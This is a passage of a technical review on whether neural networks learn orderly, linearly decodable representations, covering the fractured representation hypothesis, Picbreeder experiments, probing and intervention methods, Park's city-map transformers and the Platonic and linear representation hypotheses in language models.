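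Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, is a more extreme case. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a warning to neuroscientists. Each step produces an encrypted result that decrypts to what the ordinary calculation would have given at that step, so a system can compute with a quantity that it never holds in a linearly decodable form. But the method is too slow for many practical uses, and the paper suggests that similar practical limits may push brains and neural networks towards simpler formats. The spiral also has a practical drawback, because the network needs extra layers to undo it. It proves that disordered solutions exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them.

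### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training tends to find disordered solutions. It calls a representation fractured if the network splits one concept into disconnected pieces, and so uses different mechanisms for the same job in different contexts. A representation is entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect each other. For example, the units that change hair colour in an image generator might also change the foliage in the background. The ideal is a "unified factored representation", in which each concept has a single mechanism and separate concepts don't interfere.

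This hypothesis concerns how the whole network computes, so it doesn't directly contradict the theorems. A network could compute the ripeness of bananas with one set of units and the ripeness of mangos with another, then encode both results along the same direction in its last hidden layer. Ripeness would be linearly decodable there even though the computation was fractured.

The evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture was drawn by a small neural network that computed each pixel's colour from its coordinates. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm altered the weights and wiring of the chosen pictures' networks to produce the next generation. Kumar and colleagues took three of the resulting networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and rewrote each as an ordinary layered network that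 performs the same computation. They then gave a copy of each architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture.

The trained networks produced virtually the same pictures as the evolved ones. Since the only inputs are pixel positions, the activity of each hidden unit can also be drawn as a picture, and these pictures differed greatly between the networks. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and particular units corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves of the skull didn't match until the output layer, and many units showed fine, irregular patterns that looked nothing like a skull.

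Kumar and colleagues also varied individual weights. In the evolved networks, changing one weight widened the skull's mouth, another made the skull wink, and a third swung the apple's stem from side to side. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually broke the symmetry and distorted the picture. The researchers chose the published examples to show each method at its best, but also released the full set.

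Two of their checks bear on linear decodability. First, they trained networks with only ReLU units, and these were also disordered. Second, they examined whether a rotation of the units might be hiding order. They redrew the trained skull network's activity along its principal components (the directions of greatest variance), which made it only slightly tidier. They also changed weights along random directions, which again distorted the trained network's skull but altered the evolved one in meaningful ways. They acknowledge that principal components are only one of many possible sets of axes. They didn't run the more direct test of fitting a linear decoder for a quantity such as distance from the skull's axis of symmetry.

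Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the steps that led to each network. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything resembling a skull, and later generations built on it. Gradient descent trained the network on the finished image from the start. The evolutionary algorithm alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because when earlier researchers gave it Picbreeder images as fixed targets, with no people choosing, it produced much larger networks than the originals.

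Kumar and colleagues have less direct evidence that large models have the same problem. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. Kumar and colleagues infer that these models had separate procedures for cases that should share one. The models may instead have had a single procedure that sometimes didn't receive the right inputs.

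GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake. Kumar and colleagues say that its arithmetic may have become unified, or that it may just have learned more cases. This makes the hypothesis hard to test from behaviour alone, because inconsistent answers count as evidence of fracture but consistent answers don't count against it.

### Attempts to train orderly networks

Later work shows that gradient descent can produce more orderly networks under some conditions. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, repeatedly removed units whose activity closely resembled that of another unit in the same layer, retraining the network after each round. In one case, this reduced a network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units showed much clearer symmetry. Three standard pruning methods that kept the same number of weights didn't have this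 effect, so sparsity alone can't explain it. Order also peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture and fell off quickly in shallower or deeper networks.

To measure order, Do and colleagues changed each nonzero weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. The score is the share of weights for which the model said yes. They accept that this measure is imperfect. For example, a weight with no effect on the picture also raises the score, so the score can't distinguish well-organised weights from irrelevant ones.

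Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, add a direct pressure towards order. Their "unified factored organizer" is a second network, an autoencoder that tries to squeeze the main network's activations through a bottleneck of two to four units and then reconstruct them. The main network minimises

task loss + λ × reconstruction error,

where λ sets the strength of the pressure and rises from zero early in training. The main network therefore benefits from making its activity easy to compress. It can't do so just by shrinking its activations, because the method rescales them first.

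The autoencoder learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it might adapt to the irregular ones, and training would put less pressure on the main network to change them. One version compresses each unit's activity across many inputs, and the other compresses a whole layer's activity for one input.

With either version, gradient descent could produce a butterfly network with more symmetrical and regular units, although the butterfly's small body came out slightly less accurate. Sheppard and colleagues report that the quality of the representation, which they judged by eye, depended on the random seed.

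They then looked for a measurable benefit in a transformer that learned division modulo 97 by training on half of the 9,312 possible problems. Such networks often fit the training problems quickly but start solving the others only much later, which is known as grokking. The table gives the median number of training steps before the transformer solved 99% of the unseen problems. All runs used weight decay. In these runs, the autoencoder compressed attention weights, which determine how much a transformer draws on each earlier position in its input.

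| Autoencoder | One attention weight across many problems | A layer's attention weights for one problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98,000 | 98,000 |
| Random and never trained | Only 1 of 8 runs succeeded | 33,000 |
| Trained on all activity | 38,000 | 41,000 |
| Trained selectively | 8,000 | 13,000 |

The best version was about 12 times faster than weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the median number of steps fell from 1,255,000 to 11,000, a 114-fold speedup, although two of the eight runs with the autoencoder never succeeded. These figures include only the transformer's steps, not the training of the autoencoder.

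The speedup is large, but it is only indirect evidence about fractured representations. Compressing ordinary hidden activations, as in the butterfly networks, gave a smaller speedup, of two to three times. A random autoencoder also made training about three times faster in one version, so part of the benefit may come from any pressure to use few dimensions. Sheppard and colleagues didn't test whether latent factors became more linearly decodable.

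### Networks that draw one picture each

Those who expect multi-task training to produce order can fairly reply that the theorems give no reason to expect it in the skull experiment's networks. Each network draws a single picture, and its three outputs specify colour. The width of the skull's mouth never varies in training, so it isn't a latent factor in the theorems' sense, and no decoder could recover it. The network also receives pixel positions directly, so it has no nonlinear observation map to undo.

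They imply that drawing many pictures at once would make a difference. Suppose one network draws many perfectly symmetrical pictures from the same last hidden layer, with a linear readout for each. Each output has the same value at matching points on the left and right. If the readouts together use every direction of the hidden layer, its activations are a linear function of the outputs, so every unit must be symmetrical too. A single picture has only three outputs, which constrain at most three directions. In a wider layer, the rest of the activity can be as irregular as in the trained skull network.

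Kumar and colleagues suggest but didn't run a similar experiment, in which one network draws two, four, eight or even trillions of skulls. They think the representation might become unified at some point, but that more pictures might also just produce more fracture with a lower loss. An extra input would select which skull to draw, which is closer to training on one cued task at a time. Having the network draw all the skulls at once would test the theorems more fairly.

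Both views allow symmetry in the last hidden layer, because the network could still compute the left and right halves separately and combine the results at the end. To tell the views apart, researchers would also have to change units and weights in earlier layers and see whether the two halves of each picture change together. If the halves changed together more often as the number of pictures grew, that would favour the view that many tasks produce order. If the last layer became orderly but the earlier layers remained fractured, the theorems and the fracture hypothesis would both be right.

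Both Do and colleagues and Sheppard and colleagues also trained a separate network for each picture, so their later studies don't provide this evidence. Johnston and Fusi varied the number of tasks in their multi-task simulations, as did Vafidis and colleagues, but both groups measured how well factors could be decoded, not whether the network computed them more than once.

Sheppard and colleagues see evidence of both orderly and disordered representations in large language models. Researchers have found orderly, low-dimensional structures for topics such as counting and the days of the week, but one study found that GPT-5's performance at following instructions dropped by 18.3% when a prompt changed in ways that didn't affect its meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that representations of topics with plenty of training data may become unified, while those of sparsely covered topics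 stay fractured. They also cite Nick Cammarata's contrary suggestion in 2026 that neural networks are easier to understand than researchers had thought.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A high probe score shows that a factor is linearly decodable, but not that training made it decodable or that the network uses it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of lists of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Before any training, a linear probe could already decode the easy feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy, so a probe for it on the trained network would have succeeded even if training had contributed nothing.

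An untrained network of the same architecture is therefore a useful baseline. Control tasks instead test whether the probe itself is doing the learning. Suppose a layer has 200 units and the data include 100 varieties of fruit, each with its own typical pattern of activity. A linear probe could usually learn any list of labels for the varieties, so separating tropical from temperate fruit would reveal little about how the layer is organised. In a control task, the researcher gives each variety a random label and fits the same kind of probe. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, the original score mostly reflects memorisation. A large gap between the two scores is better evidence that the representation is organised by climate.

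Even then, the network may not use the factor. If one unit stores ripeness but the readout gives that unit zero weight, a probe would score perfectly, but changing the unit would not change any answer. Causal interventions test for this. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference in activity between inputs with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of it. Intervening on the easy feature could reverse the network's answer about it for every input without changing any answer about the hard one. The same was true of intervening on the hard feature, except when the interventions were extremely large. The network therefore used both features, and they were not entangled, at least in the last hidden layer.

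Larger sets of concepts don't always separate so well. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026), most features that interpretability methods found were sensitive to only one concept, but changing a feature often affected many concepts, even in idealised settings. So a feature that correlates with only one concept may still be a poor way to control the network.

Interventions are also disputed. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a common type, which replaces part of a network's activity with activity from another input, can create "interpretability illusions". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) responds that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a very strong intervention can also mislead, because it may overpower other mechanisms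 and make one of several look like the only one.

Neither probes nor interventions can show that a list of factors is complete. A probe for ripeness doesn't test whether the network also represents bruising, and a researcher can only intervene on a direction after finding it. If the search method favours certain kinds of factor, intervening on the factors it finds won't reveal the ones it missed.

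### Equally useful factors, unequally represented

Common search methods favour some factors because networks represent equally useful factors with very different strength. The networks with an easy and a hard feature learned to report both perfectly on new inputs, and each feature determined exactly one output. But the easy feature explained more than half of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard feature explained about 5%. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the two largest principal components, the points formed two clusters that matched the easy feature and showed almost no sign of the hard one.

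This is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee that a factor is linearly decodable but not that it has a large effect on the activations. Rescaling a factor's direction is an invertible linear transformation, and the readout can compensate with larger weights. But the scale matters if something disturbs the activations. A tenfold difference in variance means the two values of the hard feature are only about a third as far apart as those of the easy one, and smaller interventions reversed the network's answers about the hard feature.

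Part of the difference comes from the order of learning. The networks learned the easy feature first, and its variance kept growing long after they had mastered it, especially while they were learning the hard one. Training on the hard feature first reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it.

Another part of the gap comes from the number of ways to compute a nonlinear feature. A network can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking that at least one is on but not both, or by checking the two possible cases separately. These methods produce different intermediate signals, which may spread the variance over several directions. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature first and counted all activity related to its inputs.

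Features that occurred in 10% of the training examples also accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones that occurred in half of them. In transformers that output several features in sequence, the earlier ones generally had stronger representations. But the direction of the bias varies. In one set of image experiments, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly, while ResNets represented shape most strongly, though both learned shape slowest. With some optimisers, dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, could produce a slight bias towards the hard feature.

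These biases weaken the principal-component check on the skull network. An orderly factor with little variance could be spread across many components and be hard to see in any of them, although a linear decoder might still recover it.

They also affect comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues describe an experiment that measured how similarly different networks arranged the same inputs. Networks trained on both easy and hard tasks were very similar to networks trained only on the easy ones. Networks trained only on several hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs, even though the easy-task networks couldn't solve the hard tasks at all.

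## Does multi-task training explain interpretable concepts in transformers?

Researchers have found linear directions in large language models for many recognisable concepts, such as the sentiment of a film review, the truth of a statement and the latitude of a city. Training mostly consists of predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) and does not explicitly require the models to represent these concepts. Vafidis and colleagues suggest that their theorem could explain why the concepts appear anyway.

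In this argument, next-token prediction counts as many tasks at once. After the words "The mango was soft and smelled sweet, so it was", a model has to give a probability to "ripe", "rotten", "cheap" and every other token in its vocabulary. Each token is in effect a separate yes-or-no question, and the model answers all of them from the same representation. If the answers depend on a modest number of shared latent factors, and the weights on those factors vary in enough different ways across tokens, a model that predicts well should have to encode the factors linearly.

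### From the theorem to language

The theorem is about noisy observations and flat task boundaries, and extending it to language models is an analogy. Vafidis and colleagues point out that the theorem requires only that a network perform the tasks well, however it learned to do so, so ordinary pre-training could be enough. But nobody knows whether text has a fixed set of continuous factors, or whether the choice between two words corresponds to a flat boundary. Their transformer received lists of numbers instead of text.

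The later theorems about softmax readouts fit language models better, because these models end in a linear readout and a softmax. But applying them still requires a reason why the log-odds between two words should be linear in a latent factor such as ripeness.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes language modelling as training on a diverse set of tasks, and a single model can translate, add and summarise. But the context selects which of these the model does, much as a cue does. When the model is asked to translate "ripe" into French, the price of mangos doesn't affect the next token, so it needn't be in the last hidden layer. The theorems guarantee only that the factors that affect the next token at that point can be decoded.

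Earlier in the text, training is closer to training on simultaneous tasks. When a transformer processes the word "mango", the representation it forms can't depend on the questions that follow, but later positions can use that representation to answer them. However, several nonlinear layers separate the representation from the answers, and those layers can use information that isn't stored linearly. So the theorems don't guarantee linear concepts in the middle layers, where researchers often find them.

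### Seven tasks about 5,075 cities

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, by Core Francisco Park, is the most direct test of the idea in transformers trained on text. The latent factors were the map coordinates of 5,075 real cities, each with a population above 100,000. Park trained the networks only to predict the next character in lines such as `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769`, which identify each city by a random ID number and never include its coordinates.

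The table lists the seven tasks. Its last column, derived from geometry, gives the changes to the map that would leave every answer the same.

| Task | What the network has to output | Changes that don't affect the answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | Distance between two cities | Shifts, rotations and reflections |
| Perimeter | Perimeter of a polygon of cities | Shifts, rotations and reflections |
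| Angle | Angle formed by three cities | The same, plus uniform scaling |
| Compass | One of eight directions | Shifts and uniform scaling |
| Triangle area | Area between three cities | Shifts and any linear map that preserves area |
| Inside | Whether a city lies within the outline of others | Shifts and any invertible linear map |
| Crossing | Whether two line segments cross | Shifts and any invertible linear map |

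The transformers had six layers with 128 units each. Park fitted linear probes for the coordinates on 3,250 cities and tested them on 1,250 others. In transformers trained on a single task, the probes explained nearly all the variance for six of the seven tasks. This is more impressive than recovering an object's position from a photograph, because the cities' random identification numbers contain no information about location, so the network must have learned the arrangement of the cities from the answers it was trained to give.

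The crossing task was the exception. Networks trained on it alone performed near chance and never developed a map, but networks trained on crossing and any other task learned it. Park speculates that training on the other task gives the network coordinates it can use for crossing.

### How similar were the maps?

To compare networks, Park used centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each network, one makes a table with a row and a column for every city. Each entry is the dot product of two cities' activations, after subtracting the average activations over all cities. If K and L are the tables for two networks, then

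CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in K. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional to each other.

Rotating or uniformly scaling a representation doesn't change its CKA with another, but stretching it unevenly does. Suppose one network stores a map in two units, and another stores the same map at twice the width and half the height. If the cities are equally spread in both directions, the CKA is only 0.75, although a linear probe could recover the coordinates perfectly from either network. CKA is therefore stricter than linear identifiability in one respect. It also weights every direction by its variance, so activity unrelated to the map can lower the score.

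Excluding the crossing task, the similarity between networks trained on different single tasks was as low as 0.48. Between networks trained on two or three tasks each, it averaged about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6, even when they had no task in common. That is almost as high as the similarity between networks trained separately on the same pair of tasks, which was at least 0.89.

Chance can't account for this. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated representations have a CKA of roughly the number of activations divided by the number of inputs. With 256 activations per city and about 4,500 cities, chance contributes at most about 0.06.

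The amount of data is harder to rule out. Every network trained on 42 million rows in total, but each task had one million distinct rows, so a two-task network saw twice as many distinct examples as a single-task one. Park credits task diversity rather than the quantity of data. A single-task network trained on two million distinct rows would have been a useful control.

Six tasks had each produced a linearly decodable world map on their own. Adding tasks made that map dominate the activations, rather than making it decodable. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the principal components alone showed a recognisable map, without a probe.

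### Is distance one task or thousands?

In the theorems' terms, the distance task is already a large collection of tasks. The distance to Paris is one function of a city's position, the distance to Lima is another, and each city has 5,074 possible partners. Distances to three cities that aren't in a line are enough to determine a point's position on a flat map.

The order of the text also matters. Park measured the representation after the network had read the first city's number but before it read the second. At that point, the representation had to work with any second city, unlike in cued training.

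A million training rows can cover at most 8% of the about 12.9 million pairs of cities. The network could in principle keep only the first city's number and look up each answer later, but to answer correctly for the remaining pairs it needs something much more compact than a list, and coordinates are the obvious choice.

So Park's experiment never had fewer tasks than latent factors in the theorems' sense, and can't test whether decodability appears once N reaches D. The theorems also don't strictly apply, because the set of cities within 1,000 kilometres of Paris has a curved boundary and the network computes its answer through further nonlinear layers. The experiment found that the coordinates were linearly decodable anyway, which the theorems don't guarantee.

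The last column of the table suggests one reason why extra tasks might make networks more alike. Stretching the map to twice its width and half its height changes its angles but not its triangle areas, so fewer maps fit the answers to both tasks. But distances alone determine the map almost completely, and the networks trained on distance were the least like the others. They arranged the cities in thread-like strands, while networks trained on angles arranged them in something closer to a sheet. The information in the answers therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the way training proceeds must matter too.

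### Adding cities to the map

Park then fine-tuned (further trained) the seven-task network to introduce 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean, known as Atlantis. The training data combined 100,000 new examples from one task with a smaller amount of the original data. If the network used the same map for all its tasks, learning the new cities' locations through one task should have helped with the others.

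After fine-tuning on angle, the network could use the new cities for other tasks too, but after fine-tuning on distance, it could use them only for distance questions. When Park fine-tuned on pairs of tasks, the pairs that included distance often did worse than fine-tuning on just one of the two tasks. Park calls distance "divergent" because the networks trained on it alone were the least similar to the other single-task networks.

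A linear probe fitted on ordinary cities shows where the network represents the new ones. Its errors for Atlantis were nearly ten times larger when fine-tuning included the distance task than when it didn't. Atlantis's location didn't cause these errors, since the probe was as accurate there as anywhere else when the network's training data had included Atlantis from the beginning. Fine-tuning on distance caused the same problem in a network with about four times as many parameters.

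A clean map in the activations therefore doesn't imply that fine-tuning will add new knowledge to it. The theorems don't cover fine-tuning. Park mentions fractured representations as one possible reason for the failure.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Park presents the rise in similarity as partial evidence for the much broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' proposal that neural networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. Here the shadows are photographs and captions, and the networks supposedly recover the world that produced them.

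One mechanism Huh and colleagues suggest is the multitask scaling hypothesis, which holds that fewer representations are good enough for N tasks than for a smaller number, so networks that learn more tasks have fewer possible solutions. They also suggest that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and that networks are biased towards simple solutions.

The theorems limit the first mechanism. Adding a task never enlarges the set of adequate representations, but it doesn't have to shrink it. With a linear readout and optimal outputs, once the tasks span the latent space, another task about the same factors doesn't change the set. With an unrestricted readout, scrambled versions always remain in the set, and only something other than more tasks, such as a bias towards simplicity, could exclude them.

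Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. But those models may also have been larger or had more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tasks. Park's comparison isolates it better because the architecture and the total amount of training stayed the same, but it covers only one architecture and one kind of input.

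The best-known evidence comes from comparing language models with image models. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures with captions and found the ten nearest neighbours of each picture in an image model and of its caption in a language model. They scored each pair of models by the average share of neighbours that matched, which would be about 0.01 by chance. Better language models scored higher, up to 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

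Several papers in 2026 have narrowed the claim. Gröger and colleagues corrected the scores for chance by shuffling which inputs belong together. The upward trend largely disappeared for measures like CKA that compare whole representations, but remained for nearest-neighbour measures. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the nearest-neighbour measure but enlarged the collection from 1,024 pairs to 15 million, and the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They also found that recent, stronger language models no longer align better with vision.

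That fall is partly due to how the score is calculated. In a larger collection, an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it, so a high score requires a finer match between models, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also argues. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, the score stayed stable. Image and text models both seem to place cars near other cars, but an image model groups cars by pose and a language model groups them by make.

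You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found agreement on a larger scale as well. For each model, they connected all the inputs by the shortest possible network of links, then checked which links two models shared. More capable models shared more links, but the trend flattened when they also required the lengths of the shared links to match. There is still no consensus on what the models are converging to, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026).

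So the evidence favours a shared coarse arrangement over a shared representation. This doesn't count against linear identifiability, which allows two networks to stretch the same factors differently, so the distances between inputs can differ. Image and text models also receive different information. A better test of the theorems would fit a linear map between two models' representations on some inputs and score it on inputs from a different region.

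### Concepts as hidden causes of text

Two theories apply to next-token prediction directly. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts c generate both the context x and the next token y. Each concept has a finite number of values, such as ripe or unripe, and the concepts can influence one another in any way. The model's logit for a token is the dot product of the context's representation f(x) and a vector for that token. Under the theorem's conditions,

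f(x) ≈ A log p(c | x) + b,

where log p(c | x) is a list with one entry for every combination of concept values, and A and b are the same for every context.

If ripeness is the only concept, the list has two entries. Their weights in A sum to zero because they come from differences between probabilities, so the formula reduces to a fixed vector times the log-odds of "ripe". A context that makes ripeness 88% likely lies at 2 along this vector, and one that makes it 98% likely lies at 3.9. The representation therefore encodes how confident the model should be that the fruit is ripe, rather than how ripe it is.

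The result relies on several conditions:

- The model's next-token probabilities are exactly right.
- There are enough tokens with sufficiently different vectors. This is the diversity condition of Roeder and colleagues.
- The context and the next token together almost determine the concepts.
- For the tokens in the diversity condition, seeing one instead of another barely changes the probabilities of the concepts.
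- For those same tokens, the choice of token also makes little difference once the context is known.

Liu and colleagues consider the fourth condition natural, since any one token reflects only a few concepts. But the condition weakens the signal that the theorem relies on. If "ripe" and "green" were almost equally good evidence about every concept, the context would hardly affect the odds between them, so comparing them would reveal little. The approximation is useful only if its error is small compared with this signal, and the theorem doesn't state that it is.

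This formula also doesn't guarantee a linear decoder. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations, far more than the number of units in a layer, so the representation can be a linear function of all million entries without the entries being recoverable from it. Liu and colleagues derive a decoder for a simpler case, in which two contexts differ in only one concept.

They tested this on several families of language models, including Llama and DeepSeek-R1, using word pairs for 27 concepts, such as male and female. For each concept, they compared the average difference between the paired representations with the weights of a linear classifier trained on the same pairs. The differences and weights aligned when they came from the same concept, but not when they came from different concepts. This is consistent with the theory but not a severe test of it, because a classifier trained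 on those pairs would probably point roughly along their difference anyway, and unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### A rival explanation from gradient descent

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, focus more on how models learn. They also start with hidden concepts, each present or absent, and assume that every combination of concepts has its own token. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, as do "man" and "woman". The question is why the vector from "king" to "queen" should be parallel to the vector from "man" to "woman".

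Their first answer resembles the theorems already discussed. If the model has learned the same log-odds of male to female whatever the other concepts are, in every context that leaves gender open, then the relevant parts of the two vectors must be parallel. But this condition is demanding, and in their simulations the vectors were parallel even when it didn't hold.

The second answer, which is new, starts from contexts that settle a concept and so make certain tokens impossible. After a context that implies a woman, "king" should have a probability of zero, which only an infinite difference in logits would achieve. Gradient descent therefore keeps pushing "king" and "queen" apart. The same contexts have to separate "man" and "woman", so separating either pair is the same classification problem and, by the result of Soudry and colleagues, both pairs end up with the same maximum-margin direction.

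Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified part of the training problem, in which each context reveals only one concept. In simulations of the full problem with three to seven concepts, the vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means parallel. In LLaMA-2, the directions that distinguish French from Spanish sentences were closer to the directions for matching word pairs than to those for unrelated pairs, but the similarity was much lower than in the simulations.

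The two explanations overlap, because Jiang and colleagues' explanation also requires varied contexts. In their example with three concepts, a model that learned from contexts about only two of them had no single direction for the second concept, because the direction changed with the value of the first. More varied contexts separated the two concepts.

The two explanations differ on where the linearity comes from. The multi-task theorems require uncertain answers and apply to every optimal network. The gradient descent argument requires certain answers and applies only to networks that training finds. One could test this by training models on artificial text in which every continuation always has some chance of appearing. If the directions stayed parallel even when the log-odds varied with the other concepts, neither explanation would be enough.

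As Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, the proofs in both theories cover only the last layer before the output, but probes for sentiment work best in the middle layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) mentions two possible reasons why concepts would be stored along directions throughout a network. The network's layers consist largely of linear maps, which can easily use a concept stored this way. Transformers also repeatedly rescale their activations, which would disturb a concept stored in the activations' overall size. Neither reason depends on the number of tasks.

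### Do transformers split the world into parts?

In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), the latent factors are five hidden processes that run in parallel. At every step, each process emits a symbol, and the five symbols together determine one of 432 tokens. The transformer is given only the tokens, with nothing to indicate that each one combines five symbols, and its only task is to predict the next token.

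To predict well, the transformer has to track what can be inferred from past tokens about the state of every process. It could track a probability for each combination of states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Or it could track each process separately, which takes two dimensions per process, or ten in all. If the processes are independent given the tokens, tracking them separately loses no information.

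The transformers learned the separate version. During training, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance in their activity fell to about ten, whereas the joint version would have needed 135. Linear regression recovered the estimates for all five processes, and these estimates occupied orthogonal subspaces. A shortage of units doesn't explain why the transformers learned the separate version, because they had at least 120 units per layer and one with 480 gave similar results.

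This is good evidence that next-token prediction alone can lead a transformer to represent hidden factors linearly and separately. The softmax helps explain why. When the symbols are independent, the log-probability of a token is the sum of the log-probabilities of its five parts, so a linear readout can add up one contribution from each process.

But Shai and colleagues also tried processes that can't be split into separate factors without losing accuracy. The transformers still learned separate factors first and gave them up only gradually. The need to predict accurately can't explain that, because separating the factors made their predictions worse. It suggests that training is biased towards separate factors, which could produce tidy representations even where the theorems don't require them.

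### Circles, spirals and crowded layers

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which networks represent every feature they use as a direction, from a weak version, in which they represent some features that way. The survey's examples include both successes and failures.

| Feature | Arrangement | Networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Linear | LLaMA-2, Pythia |
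| Sentiment of film reviews | Linear | GPT-2 small, Pythia |
| Days of the week, months of the year | Circle | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B |
| Numbers in two-digit addition | Spiral | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, LLaMA-3 8B |
| Position of a token in a sequence | Concentric layers | A recurrent network |
| Which person runs which company | None found | GPT-J, OLMo 7B |

These findings rule out the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, and Lee and colleagues argue that claims about linearity are testable only when they specify the model, layer, feature and data. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) found circles, lines and clusters among features that all concern time.

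A circular representation of the days of the week can be consistent with the theorems. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle, both coordinates are linearly decodable and a straight line can separate each day from the other six, although no weighted sum of the coordinates gives the number of the day from 1 to 7. This is the model of Reizinger and colleagues with a circle in place of a sphere, and its latent factors are the two coordinates rather than the day number.

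The concentric layers are a clearer exception, because the network encodes position in the size of its activations rather than in a direction. The models might lack a linear representation of the relation between companies and their chief executives because few predictions depend on who runs a particular company, so a model can be nearly optimal without encoding it well. The same models did form linear representations of relations whose words often occur together, such as countries and their capitals.

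Language models are also thought to track far more concepts than a layer has units. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) notes that the directions representing these concepts can then be only nearly orthogonal. Zhou and Klindt's capacity theorem implies that a linear decoder cannot recover every factor exactly in this case, but approximate recovery can still work if few concepts are active at once.

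Suppose a layer with 4,096 units gives each concept a random direction of length 1. Two directions typically have a dot product of about 0.016. If 50 concepts are active at full strength, the readout of any other concept has an error of about 0.11, which is small enough to tell whether that concept is present (1) or absent (0). With 1,000 active concepts, the error grows to about 0.49 and the readout becomes unreliable. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features a layer can hold may grow exponentially with its number of units, even if later layers can read them only linearly.

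### Why the factors need not be human concepts

A network can learn factors other than the expected ones, as a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello did. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. The legal moves depend on which pieces belong to that player, and the rules are the same for both colours. Working out a piece's colour from whether it belongs to that player also requires knowing whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two because it only computes a weighted sum.

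In that case, people could easily understand the factor once they had thought of it. The theorems don't guarantee this. If every task depended only on how far a fruit's ripeness was from average, in either direction, an optimal network wouldn't need to distinguish unripe fruit from overripe fruit, and there might be no decoder for ripeness.

We can conclude that a network learns human concepts only if we also assume that the correct answers depend on the world through those concepts, in a roughly linear way. This is plausible for language, because people wrote the text and have words for the distinctions that matter to them. But then the human concepts come from the data, and multi-task training explains only why the network represents them linearly. Liu et al. and Jiang et al. both build this assumption into their models by defining the hidden variables as human-interpretable concepts.

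The premise must also single out ripeness rather than a mixture such as "ripe and slightly large", for example by assuming that most tasks use only a few factors.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related philosophical objection, the disjunction problem. If a pattern of activity occurs whenever a network is shown a mango or a mango-shaped soap, correlations alone can't determine whether the pattern represents mangos and is sometimes mistaken, or represents "mango or soap" and is always right. The paper suggests looking at what the network uses the pattern for in its tasks.

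People also influence which concepts researchers find. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often try to make AI systems reason like humans, which could by itself make the systems' representations more human-like. A probe can also find only the concepts someone thought to test. In Park's single-task networks, the probes usually recovered a recognisable map of the world, but the networks looked very different from one another when Park rotated the same activations to show directions the probes ignored.
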